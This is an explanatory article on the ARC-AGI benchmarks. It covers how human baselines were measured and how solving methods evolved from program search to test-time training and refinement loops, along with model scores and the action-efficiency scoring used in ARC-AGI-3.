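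Scores can reveal information about private tasks even if nobody sees the tasks themselves. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate that organisers gave out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks between 2020 and 2024. An entrant who changes a program and sees its score rise learns a little about the tasks, and this can add up over thousands of submissions. The public and private sets also differed in difficulty, so a system that did worse on the private tasks may have overfitted to the public ones or may just have faced harder puzzles.

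ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks of mixed difficulty and public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Its designers matched the three evaluation sets using human results, so average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between them. A system that does much better on the public set than on the private one is therefore probably overfitted to the public tasks. In the 2025 competition, entrants' programs ran without internet access, and entrants saw only their semi-private scores until the contest closed.

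### What ARC-AGI-2 added

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A single idea such as "objects fall down" is often enough to solve one. Entrants in the 2020 competition together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly with programs that searched huge numbers of candidate rules. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed the tasks those entrants had solved and wrote new ones with more objects and more concepts per task.

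Many of the new tasks combine rules. In one public example, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize some coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. Each operation is simple, but a solver that finds only two of the three gets no credit. In another task, the position and orientation of each object depend on the one placed before it, so the solver has to work them out in order.

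Other tasks have a rule that depends on context. In one, the solver has to stack shapes at the side of the grid, and the colour of the shapes' outlines determines which side. ARC-AGI-2 also uses symbols that have meaning only within one puzzle. For example, a task may include a key made of coloured rectangles with holes. If the rectangle with two holes is red, every shape with two holes must become red. The solver has to work out that the rectangles are a key, since nothing in the grid marks them as one.

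To find out whether people without special training could still solve such puzzles, the designers had to test them on people.

### People on ARC-AGI-1

Early tests involved only a few people. Chollet reports that three people with high IQs tried the 2019 tasks and that each task was solved by at least one of them. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people later took the private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. This is good evidence that capable people can solve the puzzles, but two people can't represent the general public.

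In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) made the first large-scale estimate of human accuracy on ARC. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five random tasks from either the training set or the public evaluation set. About ten to twelve people tried each task. Participants had no time limit and three attempts per task, and after each attempt they learned only whether it was right. Average accuracy was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks.

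Those averages depend a good deal on the number of attempts. On the evaluation tasks, people got 47.8% right at the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. The averages are also uncertain because about a quarter of the participants in the evaluation group did not finish. The average would have been 55.9% if they had failed all the tasks they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

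People also varied widely. In the evaluation group, 33.8% solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. Yet 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person. LeGris and colleagues therefore distinguish performance (what a typical online worker does at a given rate of pay) from competence (whether any person can solve the task). Participants received $10 and a possible $1 bonus, so they had little financial reason to keep working on a hard puzzle.

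Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave people many more puzzles each. They chose 75 training tasks and allowed three attempts at each. Forty people recruited through a university job board, with an experimenter supervising over a video call, solved 89.5% on average. A separate group of 220 people working online without supervision averaged 80.1%, with individual scores from 13.7% to 100%. The averages differed by almost ten points on identical puzzles, but the groups differed in recruitment and pay as well as supervision, so the study can't show which of these mattered.

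The longer sessions also tested whether practice helps. Chollet had expected it wouldn't, because every task has a new rule. As the online group worked through the puzzles, they started drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate. This result fits Chollet's expectation, though fatigue could have hidden some learning.

Errors in this study were systematic. On one task, completing a rotating pattern, 54 people gave the right answer at the first attempt, but more gave one of three common wrong answers, probably because they had found other rules that seemed to fit the demonstrations. Tasks with more complex rules were harder, while grid size made almost no difference. This suggests that the difficulty lies in finding the rule rather than filling in the cells.

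### People on ARC-AGI-2

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 people in person in San Diego, in 90-minute sessions. Participants received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Many of those grids are not in the final benchmark. Profession, programming experience and self-reported skill at puzzles had no clear relationship with performance.

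The researchers treated looking at a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked briefly and moved on counted as failing it. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* points out that the payment scheme encouraged this. People had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so the best way to earn money was to skip the hard ones. The 62% therefore partly reflects how people chose to spend their time.

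After the designers selected the final tasks, the success rate was 66% across all attempted test grids and 75% when they aggregated the results by task. ARC Prize's launch post gives the average person's score as 60%. The LessWrong post estimates at most about 53% for the semi-private set, which is used for official model scores. That estimate is based on the nine or ten people who tried each task in the set, of whom an average of 4.8 solved it. The easier training tasks probably explain why the paper's figures are higher.

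| Study | People | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two early testers | 2 | ARC-AGI-1, private | 97% and 98% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 783 | ARC-AGI-1, training | 76.2% on average |
| LeGris and colleagues | 946 | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 64.2% on average |
| Ahn and colleagues, supervised | 40 | 75 from ARC-AGI-1, training | 89.5% on average |
| Ahn and colleagues, online | 220 | 75 from ARC-AGI-1, training | 80.1% on average |
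| Chollet and colleagues | 407 | ARC-AGI-2 candidates | 62% of attempts |

How long people take is less clear than how often they succeed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report on the third generation, gives averages of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The other studies don't support a tenfold difference. In the San Diego study, the average was 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds). LeGris and colleagues' participants took over four minutes per attempt on ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but in successful attempts they spent only about one minute thinking and much of the rest drawing. In Ahn and colleagues' online group, half of the first edits came within 25 seconds. Thirty seconds therefore looks like a fair estimate of how long people take to see an ARC-AGI-1 rule, but producing the answer seems to take longer.

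### Two solvers or the average person

ARC Prize often states that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, meaning that at least two people solved each task within two attempts. The figure doesn't show that any one person solved all the tasks, or that a typical person would.

The share of tasks that at least two people solve can be much higher than the average person's score. Suppose nine people try each task, and each has a 50% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that fewer than two succeed is $10/2^9$, or about 2%. So about 98% of the tasks would have at least two solvers, although the average person would score only 50%.

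The figure is exactly 100% because ARC Prize dropped the tasks that failed the criterion, more than 300 of them according to the LessWrong post. Some tasks also pass by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task, a random group of nine still has about a 26% chance of including two or more who can. For tasks with several test grids, the criterion was also looser than the scoring rule, since a person counted as a solver after getting just one grid right.

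The two-person criterion is still useful because if two members of the public solved a task, nobody can dismiss a machine's failure on it by calling the puzzle impossible. But the criterion is a poor benchmark for a machine's total score. A model's score comes from one system attempting every task, while the human 100% pools the successes of hundreds of people, each of whom saw only some of the tasks. A fair machine equivalent would pool hundreds of different models and count a task as solved if any two of them solved it.

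A claim that a machine does better than a typical person should be checked against the average human score under the same conditions. ARC Prize's launch post gives averages of 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1 and 60% for ARC-AGI-2, both for two attempts. But LeGris and colleagues found 64.2% for three attempts and 60.2% for two. With two attempts, the averages are therefore almost the same, which is surprising because ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be harder. The ARC-AGI-2 participants in San Diego had a much larger financial incentive to solve puzzles, so the similar averages don't show that the two versions are equally difficult for people.

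Comparing a model with a highly capable person would require results from individuals who attempted a whole evaluation set. The two early testers did this for ARC-AGI-1, but according to the LessWrong post, nobody is known to have scored 100% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 is well above every reported human average, and its shortfall from 100% is not evidence that people still do better.

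The same post suggested that human averages might be low because some tasks have several equally good answers, and it predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 has since scored above 95%. Two attempts can cover two equally good answers but not three or more, so unless answers have leaked, few tasks can have three or more. Most of the tasks people missed were probably just hard for them.

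## Why did ARC defeat deep learning for five years, and what solved it?

People solve most ARC puzzles without practice, but machines took years to catch up. In 2020 the best program solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and in early 2024 the record was still 33%. Deep learning was advancing quickly almost everywhere else, but it struggled with ARC because of how developers normally use it. They train a network on many examples, which adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output), then freeze the weights and apply the network to new cases. That works well when there are many examples of one rule. An ARC puzzle has a new rule and about three examples, so a frozen network that answers straight away can solve it only if its training covered something close to that rule.

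The methods that eventually worked all do much of their work after they have received the puzzle.

### A search through hand-written operations

Johan Sokrates Wind, who won the 2020 competition, used no deep learning. Wind's program had 142 built-in grid operations, such as cutting out an object or mirroring the grid. In outline, it applied every operation to the "before" grids and then to the results, building chains of up to four operations. It kept the chains that reproduced the "after" grids, preferred the simpler ones, and ran them on the test grid.

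There are $142^4$, or about 407 million, chains of exactly four operations. The program could search them because many chains produce the same grid and it dropped the duplicates. But each additional step multiplies the number of chains by 142, so faster computers extend the search very little. The program also fails on a short rule if the rule needs an operation that Wind didn't think of.

This kind of search has since improved. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network. It evolves candidate rules and favours those that compress the demonstrations most. It solves 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Its score on hidden tasks might be lower, but even a modest score is interesting at that price.

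### One pass over a line of numerals

Language models had been trained on far more data than any ARC entrant could collect, but this helped them surprisingly little. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, solved about 5% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks when it answered directly. A base language model writes its answer piece by piece, with a fixed amount of computation for each piece. If it starts with the wrong rule, it can't check that rule against the second demonstration and go back.

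The format of the puzzles made this worse. Here are two bars, each three cells long, first as grids and then as the text a model receives:

```
vertical bar      horizontal bar

0 0 3 0 0         0 0 0 0 0
0 0 3 0 0         0 3 3 3 0
0 0 3 0 0         0 0 0 0 0

0 0 3 0 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 3 3 3 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The cells of the horizontal bar stay together in the text, while those of the vertical bar end up five places apart. In a grid 30 cells wide, they would be 30 places apart. The model therefore has to use the grid's width, which varies from puzzle to puzzle, to work out which numerals belong to the same object.

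Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) investigated how much this matters in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 especially simple ARC tasks when given the grids as text. It did better on 1D-ARC, a set of single-row puzzles they built so that an object's cells are always neighbours in the text. However, that could be because one-row puzzles have fewer cells and fewer possible rules. A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the original puzzles and using a separate program to give GPT-4 a list of the objects in each grid. This nearly doubled the number of ARC tasks it solved.

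So the text did make objects harder for GPT-4 to identify. But the list also left GPT-4 with less reasoning to do, because someone had already decided what counts as an object. Even with that help, GPT-4 failed about half of a set of tasks chosen for being easy.

### Training on the puzzle itself

The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 competition, scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1 using test-time training. Their program trained the network further on each puzzle's demonstrations before answering it.

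In test-time training on the box puzzle, the program can hide the "after" grid of one of the three demonstrations and have the network predict it from the other two. It then compares the prediction with the hidden grid and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Hiding each "after" grid in turn gives three exercises. Rotating and mirroring all the grids of an exercise in the same way gives eight versions of each, or 24 in total, and consistently swapping colours gives thousands more. Each version still has a single rule because the changes apply to every grid in it: "objects fall down" may become "objects fall left", for example. After this practice the network answers the real test grid, and the program restores the original weights for the next puzzle.

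The ARChitects also had a careful method for choosing an answer, summarised in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026). The network gives a probability for each possible next cell, and the program keeps extending every partial grid whose overall probability stays above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, no more than ten finished grids can survive, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The program then rotates and mirrors the puzzle and calculates each surviving grid's probability in every version. A correct answer should be probable in all of them, whereas a mistake often depends on one orientation.

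A competition score doesn't show how much of this success came from test-time training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek et al., 2024) compared fine-tuned models with and without test-time training, and found that it made them up to six times as accurate.

The competition's record rose to 55.5% that year, but the prize went to the ARChitects, the highest-scoring eligible team. ARC Prize (2024) was surprised that scores on a separate leaderboard rose at about the same pace, since its entrants could use the largest commercial models and 1,000 times the computing budget. Adapting a small model to each puzzle then improved scores about as much as using a far larger model.

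### Puzzles made by the million

Test-time training starts from a network already trained on ARC-style puzzles, but the 800 public tasks provide little training data, so developers wrote programs to generate more. RE-ARC has a generator for each ARC-AGI-1 training task. Each generator can produce unlimited new grids for its task's rule, such as "recolour what the box encloses", but no new rules. For BARC, researchers had a language model write new generators, using existing ones as examples. They used the output to train some models to write a program for the rule and others to produce the answer grid directly.

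NVARC, the team that won in 2025, was formed by NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. It combined a large set of synthetic puzzles with the ARChitects' method. The team trained its model on 3.26 million samples, counting rotated and recoloured copies, and reached 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. According to NVIDIA, the model had only 4 billion parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* puts the cost at 20 cents per task.

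Nguyen and Trinh tested whether still more puzzles would improve NVARC's model. They generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules and took unusual care to avoid ambiguity, accepting a puzzle only if its grids ruled out a shortlist of similar rules and if 12 simple shortcuts, such as copying one of the demonstrated outputs, failed to solve it. None of the models they trained on these puzzles beat one they had trained on 1,920 real ARC tasks. Training on the real tasks raised the average semi-private score only from 28.96% to 31.72%.

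The synthetic puzzles may have been too unlike ARC. Their typical input had about twice as many cells, and the output had the same dimensions as the input in 10% of cases, compared with 70% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. The result shows that more well-formed puzzles aren't enough, but it doesn't show that synthetic puzzles are useless, and NVARC's own success suggests they can be useful.

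Small differences between such scores also mean little, because identical runs of NVARC's model varied with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Case and Danger conclude that AlexNot combined with NVARC is better than either part. They are probably right, but the combination's score of 31.53% is only about two and a half points above the average Nguyen and Trinh measured for NVARC alone.

### o3 and the price of thinking longer

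A few weeks after the 2024 competition closed, OpenAI showed with its o3 preview that a commercial model could do much better without a program designed around ARC. The model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at a low-compute setting and 88% at a high-compute one. According to ARC Prize's announcement, it reasoned at length and generated six separate solutions to each puzzle at the low setting and 1,024 at the high one.

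Chollet and colleagues estimate that the low setting cost $200 per task and the high setting $20,000, a hundred times as much for a gain of 12 percentage points. These figures are rough because the preview never had a public price. ARC Prize initially estimated about $20 per task for the low setting, then revised its estimate using the much higher price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model.

OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, but it means o3's success can't be credited to longer reasoning alone.

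ARC Prize interprets a model's written reasoning as a program in ordinary language, which the model corrects while reasoning. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to make corrections, whether or not the puzzle needs them. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

### Very small networks

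Systems other than language models can also revise an answer. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from 2025, is a network of 27 million parameters with no language training. It has a slow and a fast module, inspired by the brain, and it scored about 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested the model's parts to find out why it did so well. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary network of the same size made little difference. The loop that feeds the model's answer back in for another round mattered much more, and the first extra round added 13 points.

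ARC Prize also removed the other puzzles from the training data, leaving only the demonstrations from the test tasks. The score fell to 31%, so the model kept most of its performance. It had mainly been learning the specific puzzles it would be tested on, which makes the approach similar to test-time training.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model kept the loop but dropped the hierarchy. It has 7 million parameters and stores its current answer along with a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each round it updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the answer and the notes so far, and then uses the notes to update the answer. It stops after up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

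CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains only on the puzzle it is solving, starting from random weights each time and taking about 20 minutes. Training adjusts its 76,000 parameters to describe the puzzle's grids as briefly as possible, on the theory that the shortest description will contain the rule. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, about the same share as Wind's program solved on the private set. Its design includes some built-in knowledge, such as that a rotated or recoloured puzzle is still the same kind of puzzle.

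These methods are also cheap. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The 67 cents covered all 400 public evaluation tasks. The network learned from the training tasks and the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks, with the test answers hidden. It reached only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal reports that by the end of 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

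### Propose, test, revise

An ARC solver can check a rule before answering by testing it on the puzzle's demonstrations. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, and his software kept those that turned every demonstration's input grid into the correct output grid. This method scored over 40% on the semi-private set, compared with 5% when GPT-4o answered directly.

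ARC Prize calls methods that go on to improve their candidate rules "refinement loops". The system proposes some rules, tests them on the demonstrations, uses the errors to write better ones, and repeats. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize (2025) called the refinement loop the central theme of the year. Jeremy Berman's version evolves rules in plain English. Eric Pang's evolves Python programs and builds a library of useful pieces that it can reuse on later puzzles. SOAR, from Julien Pourcel and colleagues, also trains the language model on its own earlier searches, so its proposals improve over time.

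The company Poetiq applied such a loop to commercial models. Its software has the model write code for a puzzle, runs and checks the code, fixes errors, and combines several independent runs, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains. With Gemini 3 Pro, the software raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

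Testing on the demonstrations can't catch every mistake. For example, a loop that stops at the first successful program might return the box puzzle's coordinate rule. Nguyen and Trinh make the same point about ARC programs in general. In their own system, though, a program that passed the demonstrations was usually right on the test grid too, so the check is worth having. The solver can also use its second attempt to submit the program's output if that differs from the answer it reached by reasoning.

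### From 3% to 96% on ARC-AGI-2

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, nearly every method that had worked on ARC-AGI-1 failed on it. Base language models scored 0% and reasoning models a few percent. ARC Prize estimated from partial testing that the o3 preview would score about 4% at the setting at which it had scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1.

Commercial models then improved quickly. The scores below are for the semi-private set, and anyone can download and run the Qwen model. The Claude Opus 4.8 scores come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, the Qwen scores from Nguyen and Trinh, and the rest from ARC Prize's analysis of 2025.

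| System | When tested | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 2026 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 2026 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low effort | 2026 | 22.8% | Not given |
| Qwen3.8-27B, highest effort | 2026 | 42.4% | $0.45 |

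Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes that model's cost as slightly higher than that of earlier leaders. On ARC-AGI-1, five recent models from three companies all score 98.5% in ARC Prize's table, probably because they all fail on the same one or two tasks. The test can no longer separate these models, but it still separates weaker ones. Reflection's Beam 1.0, from October 2026, scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

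The competition measures something different, because entrants can't use a commercial model over the internet. Their programs run offline on four modest graphics chips and have twelve hours for 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes each. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private set for 2026, the final year of the contest in this format.

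Four teams passed it. In the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%. Chen's score is about four and a half points below GPT-6.2's, or five to six tasks out of 120. The two systems answered different hidden tasks, but the sets are about equally hard for people, so a program that runs offline for cents per task is now close to the best commercial models.

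Frieder describes one of the top-ranked entries. Several copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, work on a puzzle separately, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. Another component then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. To fit the model onto the competition's hardware, the developers removed some of its parts and stored the remaining weights at lower precision. One selected submission also used weights that they had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The best submission scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

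Nguyen and Trinh used the same open model on the same hardware with the same time limit, and their best score was 56.67%. They too had shrunk the model and given it a tool for checking programs. The thirty-point difference between the two systems must come from how the developers organised the work and from any further training, though the published scores don't show how much each contributed. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

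### Poor perception, too little data or no time to reason?

Poor perception of grids is the easiest explanation to test, because the format has hardly changed. Models still receive the puzzles as rows of numerals, and the best now solve over 95% of ARC-AGI-2, so the format can't have been what made ARC impossible. It did make the puzzles harder for a model that had to answer at once. A reasoning model can first write down where the objects are, a step that Xu and colleagues used a separate program to do for GPT-4. Small networks have less capacity for this, and their designers still find it useful to build in the grid's two dimensions. Vakde's network has a separate position code for the two dimensions, and the ARChitects did much better in 2025 after switching to a model designed for two-dimensional grids.

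A lack of similar training data probably explains part of deep learning's failure on ARC, but not all of it. NVARC's model learned from millions of puzzle samples, and the o3 preview had trained on real ARC tasks. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's standard colour names in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned them, so its training data probably included many ARC puzzles. But CompressARC solves a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with no training data beyond the puzzle it is solving. And Akyürek and colleagues' models did far worse without test-time training, even though they had been trained on similar puzzles beforehand.

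The third explanation, that early systems did too little work on each puzzle after receiving it, has the best evidence. Several comparisons keep the model the same and change only that work, so training data can't explain the higher scores. GPT-4o went from 5% to over 40% on ARC-AGI-1 when it could write many programs and have them checked. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro gained 23 points from Poetiq's loop, and Qwen3.8-27B gained almost 20 from a higher effort setting.

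But this explanation is also incomplete. Wind's 2020 program did all its computation on the puzzle itself and scored about 20%, because it could only search among rules that its operations could express. The o3 preview reasoned at length but scored only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort scored 34 points more than Opus 4.5 at nearly the same cost per task. Cost is an imperfect measure of computation, but a gap that large suggests that the newer model uses computation more effectively, rather than just using more of it.

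The most plausible explanation is that deep learning failed until 2024 because systems didn't work on each puzzle individually, and that progress since then has come increasingly from training models to do that work well. It is much less certain whether the models improved by learning to reason in general or by practising on puzzles like ARC's, since the companies don't publish their training data. In December 2025, ARC Prize judged that the remaining gap between the competition's entrants and a score of 85% was mostly an engineering problem. Within a year four teams had passed 85%, and Frieder's account of a leading entry contains a great deal of engineering and no fundamentally new idea.

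## What changes when the solver must discover the rules and the goal by acting?

In a grid puzzle, the solver receives every demonstration at the start and knows that it must produce a grid. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, has no demonstrations. In each of its 135 small games, or environments, the player must find out by playing what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. One player may work out a rule after three well-chosen moves while another needs fifty, and ARC Prize scores that difference by counting actions.

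### A game without instructions

On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, the actions are five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, though some games use only a few. Nothing moves while the player thinks, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the controls work, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

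Like the grid puzzles, the games rely on core knowledge, but they also include simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and objects that pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They published the games under four-character codes because the names might hint at the goal.

In cd82, one of the public games, the top left of the screen shows a small target pattern. The player controls a container, using one key to rotate it and another to apply paint. The container's orientation determines which side gets the new colour, so the player has to turn it the right way before painting to recreate the target and complete the level. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains these mechanics, but players get no explanation. They can discover what the keys do by pressing each one and comparing the grid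 before and after. However, nothing marks the pattern in the corner as the goal, so they have to guess that it is, and they get confirmation only when the next level appears.

Of the eleven people who played the game cd82 in ARC Prize's tests, eight finished all six levels and two got no further than level 2. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that the game is hard at the start rather than throughout, since most people who got past level 2 finished it.

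To keep players from winning by luck, ARC Prize had programs press keys at random for up to a million steps per game, and allowed at most one success in 10,000 tries on a level, except on opening levels, which could be easier. Random play beats the first level of the game ls20 one time in 355. The designers also wanted every game to be new. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. This is a rough, practical version of the shortest-program measure in Chollet's formula.

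Twenty-five of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less than it did in earlier generations. ARC Prize reversed the old ratio of public to hidden tasks because it believes commercial models had trained on so many ARC-like puzzles that they hardly needed to adapt to new ones. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a score on those games means little unless one knows how the system got it.

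### The score counts actions

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. Suppose a system completes level $l$ in $a_l$ actions, and the human baseline for that level is $h_l$ actions. The system's score for the level is:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

The formula in the technical report squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32. But the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum. Because of the squaring, a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level instead of 50%.

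Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the game's score is:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term is the weighted share of levels completed, so a system can't make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average of $E$ over all games in a set.

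Here is an invented system's record on an invented game with six levels:

| Level (also its weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 1.15 (4.00 before the cap) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 125 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21 and the weighted scores to 8.85, so the system gets 42% for the game. Completing only five of the six levels would have earned at most $15/21$, or 71%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline, which on level 6 would be 300 actions. This has little effect on the score, because finishing at that point would have earned only 4% of the credit for that level.

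Very different performances can get the same percentage on this scale. A system that finishes every level of every game but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. So does one that plays a quarter of the games perfectly and completes no levels in the rest. A system can also score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that 100% means matching or beating it on every level. In a six-level game, a system could take twice as many actions as the baseline on level 1 and still get 100% if it used few enough actions on the other five.

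The count includes only actions, so a system can reason for an hour or run a thousand calculations before pressing a key without adding to it. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a system needs, which is close to Chollet's idea of learning efficiency.

### How well people do

ARC Prize tested people in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished, and didn't tell them the test had anything to do with AI. They had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes. According to the technical report, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

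A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two people finished it. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore combines the results of many players, as does its claim about ARC-AGI-2. Its table of results for the public games, which are the easier ones, shows that players finished the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

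The baseline comes only from people who completed the level. At launch it was the second-best player's number of actions. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median, using the higher of the two middle counts when the number of players is even. In at least one level, the shortest solution depended on an early choice that players couldn't have known was important, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, because one weak level could pull down the score of an otherwise excellent game. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

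The median can still depend on luck when very few players finish a level. Only two people finished bp35, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two. People who reach a last level are also likely to be better at the game than those who got stuck earlier, so the baseline probably gets more demanding in later levels.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, goes further and calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. The complaint is fair to the extent that the 100% is a selection rule and not an average score. It doesn't explain away the gap at launch, though. The best model scored 0.5%, and even one that took ten times as many actions as people would have got 1% if it had completed everything and ARC Prize had let it continue. The models were mostly failing to complete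 levels at all. momom2 also objects that the score can't show superhuman performance. That was unimportant in March 2026, but by September it mattered.

### How early models failed

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. To find out why the scores were so low, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of these two models playing the public games. It wrote down the right strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

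The most common problem was that a model correctly noticed what an action did but didn't work out what the action was for. By its fourth action on cd82, Opus 4.7 had found the key that rotates the container, and by its sixth it had found the key that applies paint. It never combined these into a plan to orient the container, paint, and match the pattern in the corner, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as the arcade game Breakout, and spent its actions testing Breakout's rules. The designers had removed letters and familiar pictures to keep solvers from relying on outside knowledge, but a vague resemblance was enough to mislead the model. People presumably see such resemblances too, but the model kept acting on them when the game didn't respond as expected.

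In other cases, a model completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking each target to "fill" it until the attempt ended. A wrong rule can also fit all the demonstrations in a grid puzzle, but in the game the player could have looked for a move that would distinguish the wrong rule from the right one.

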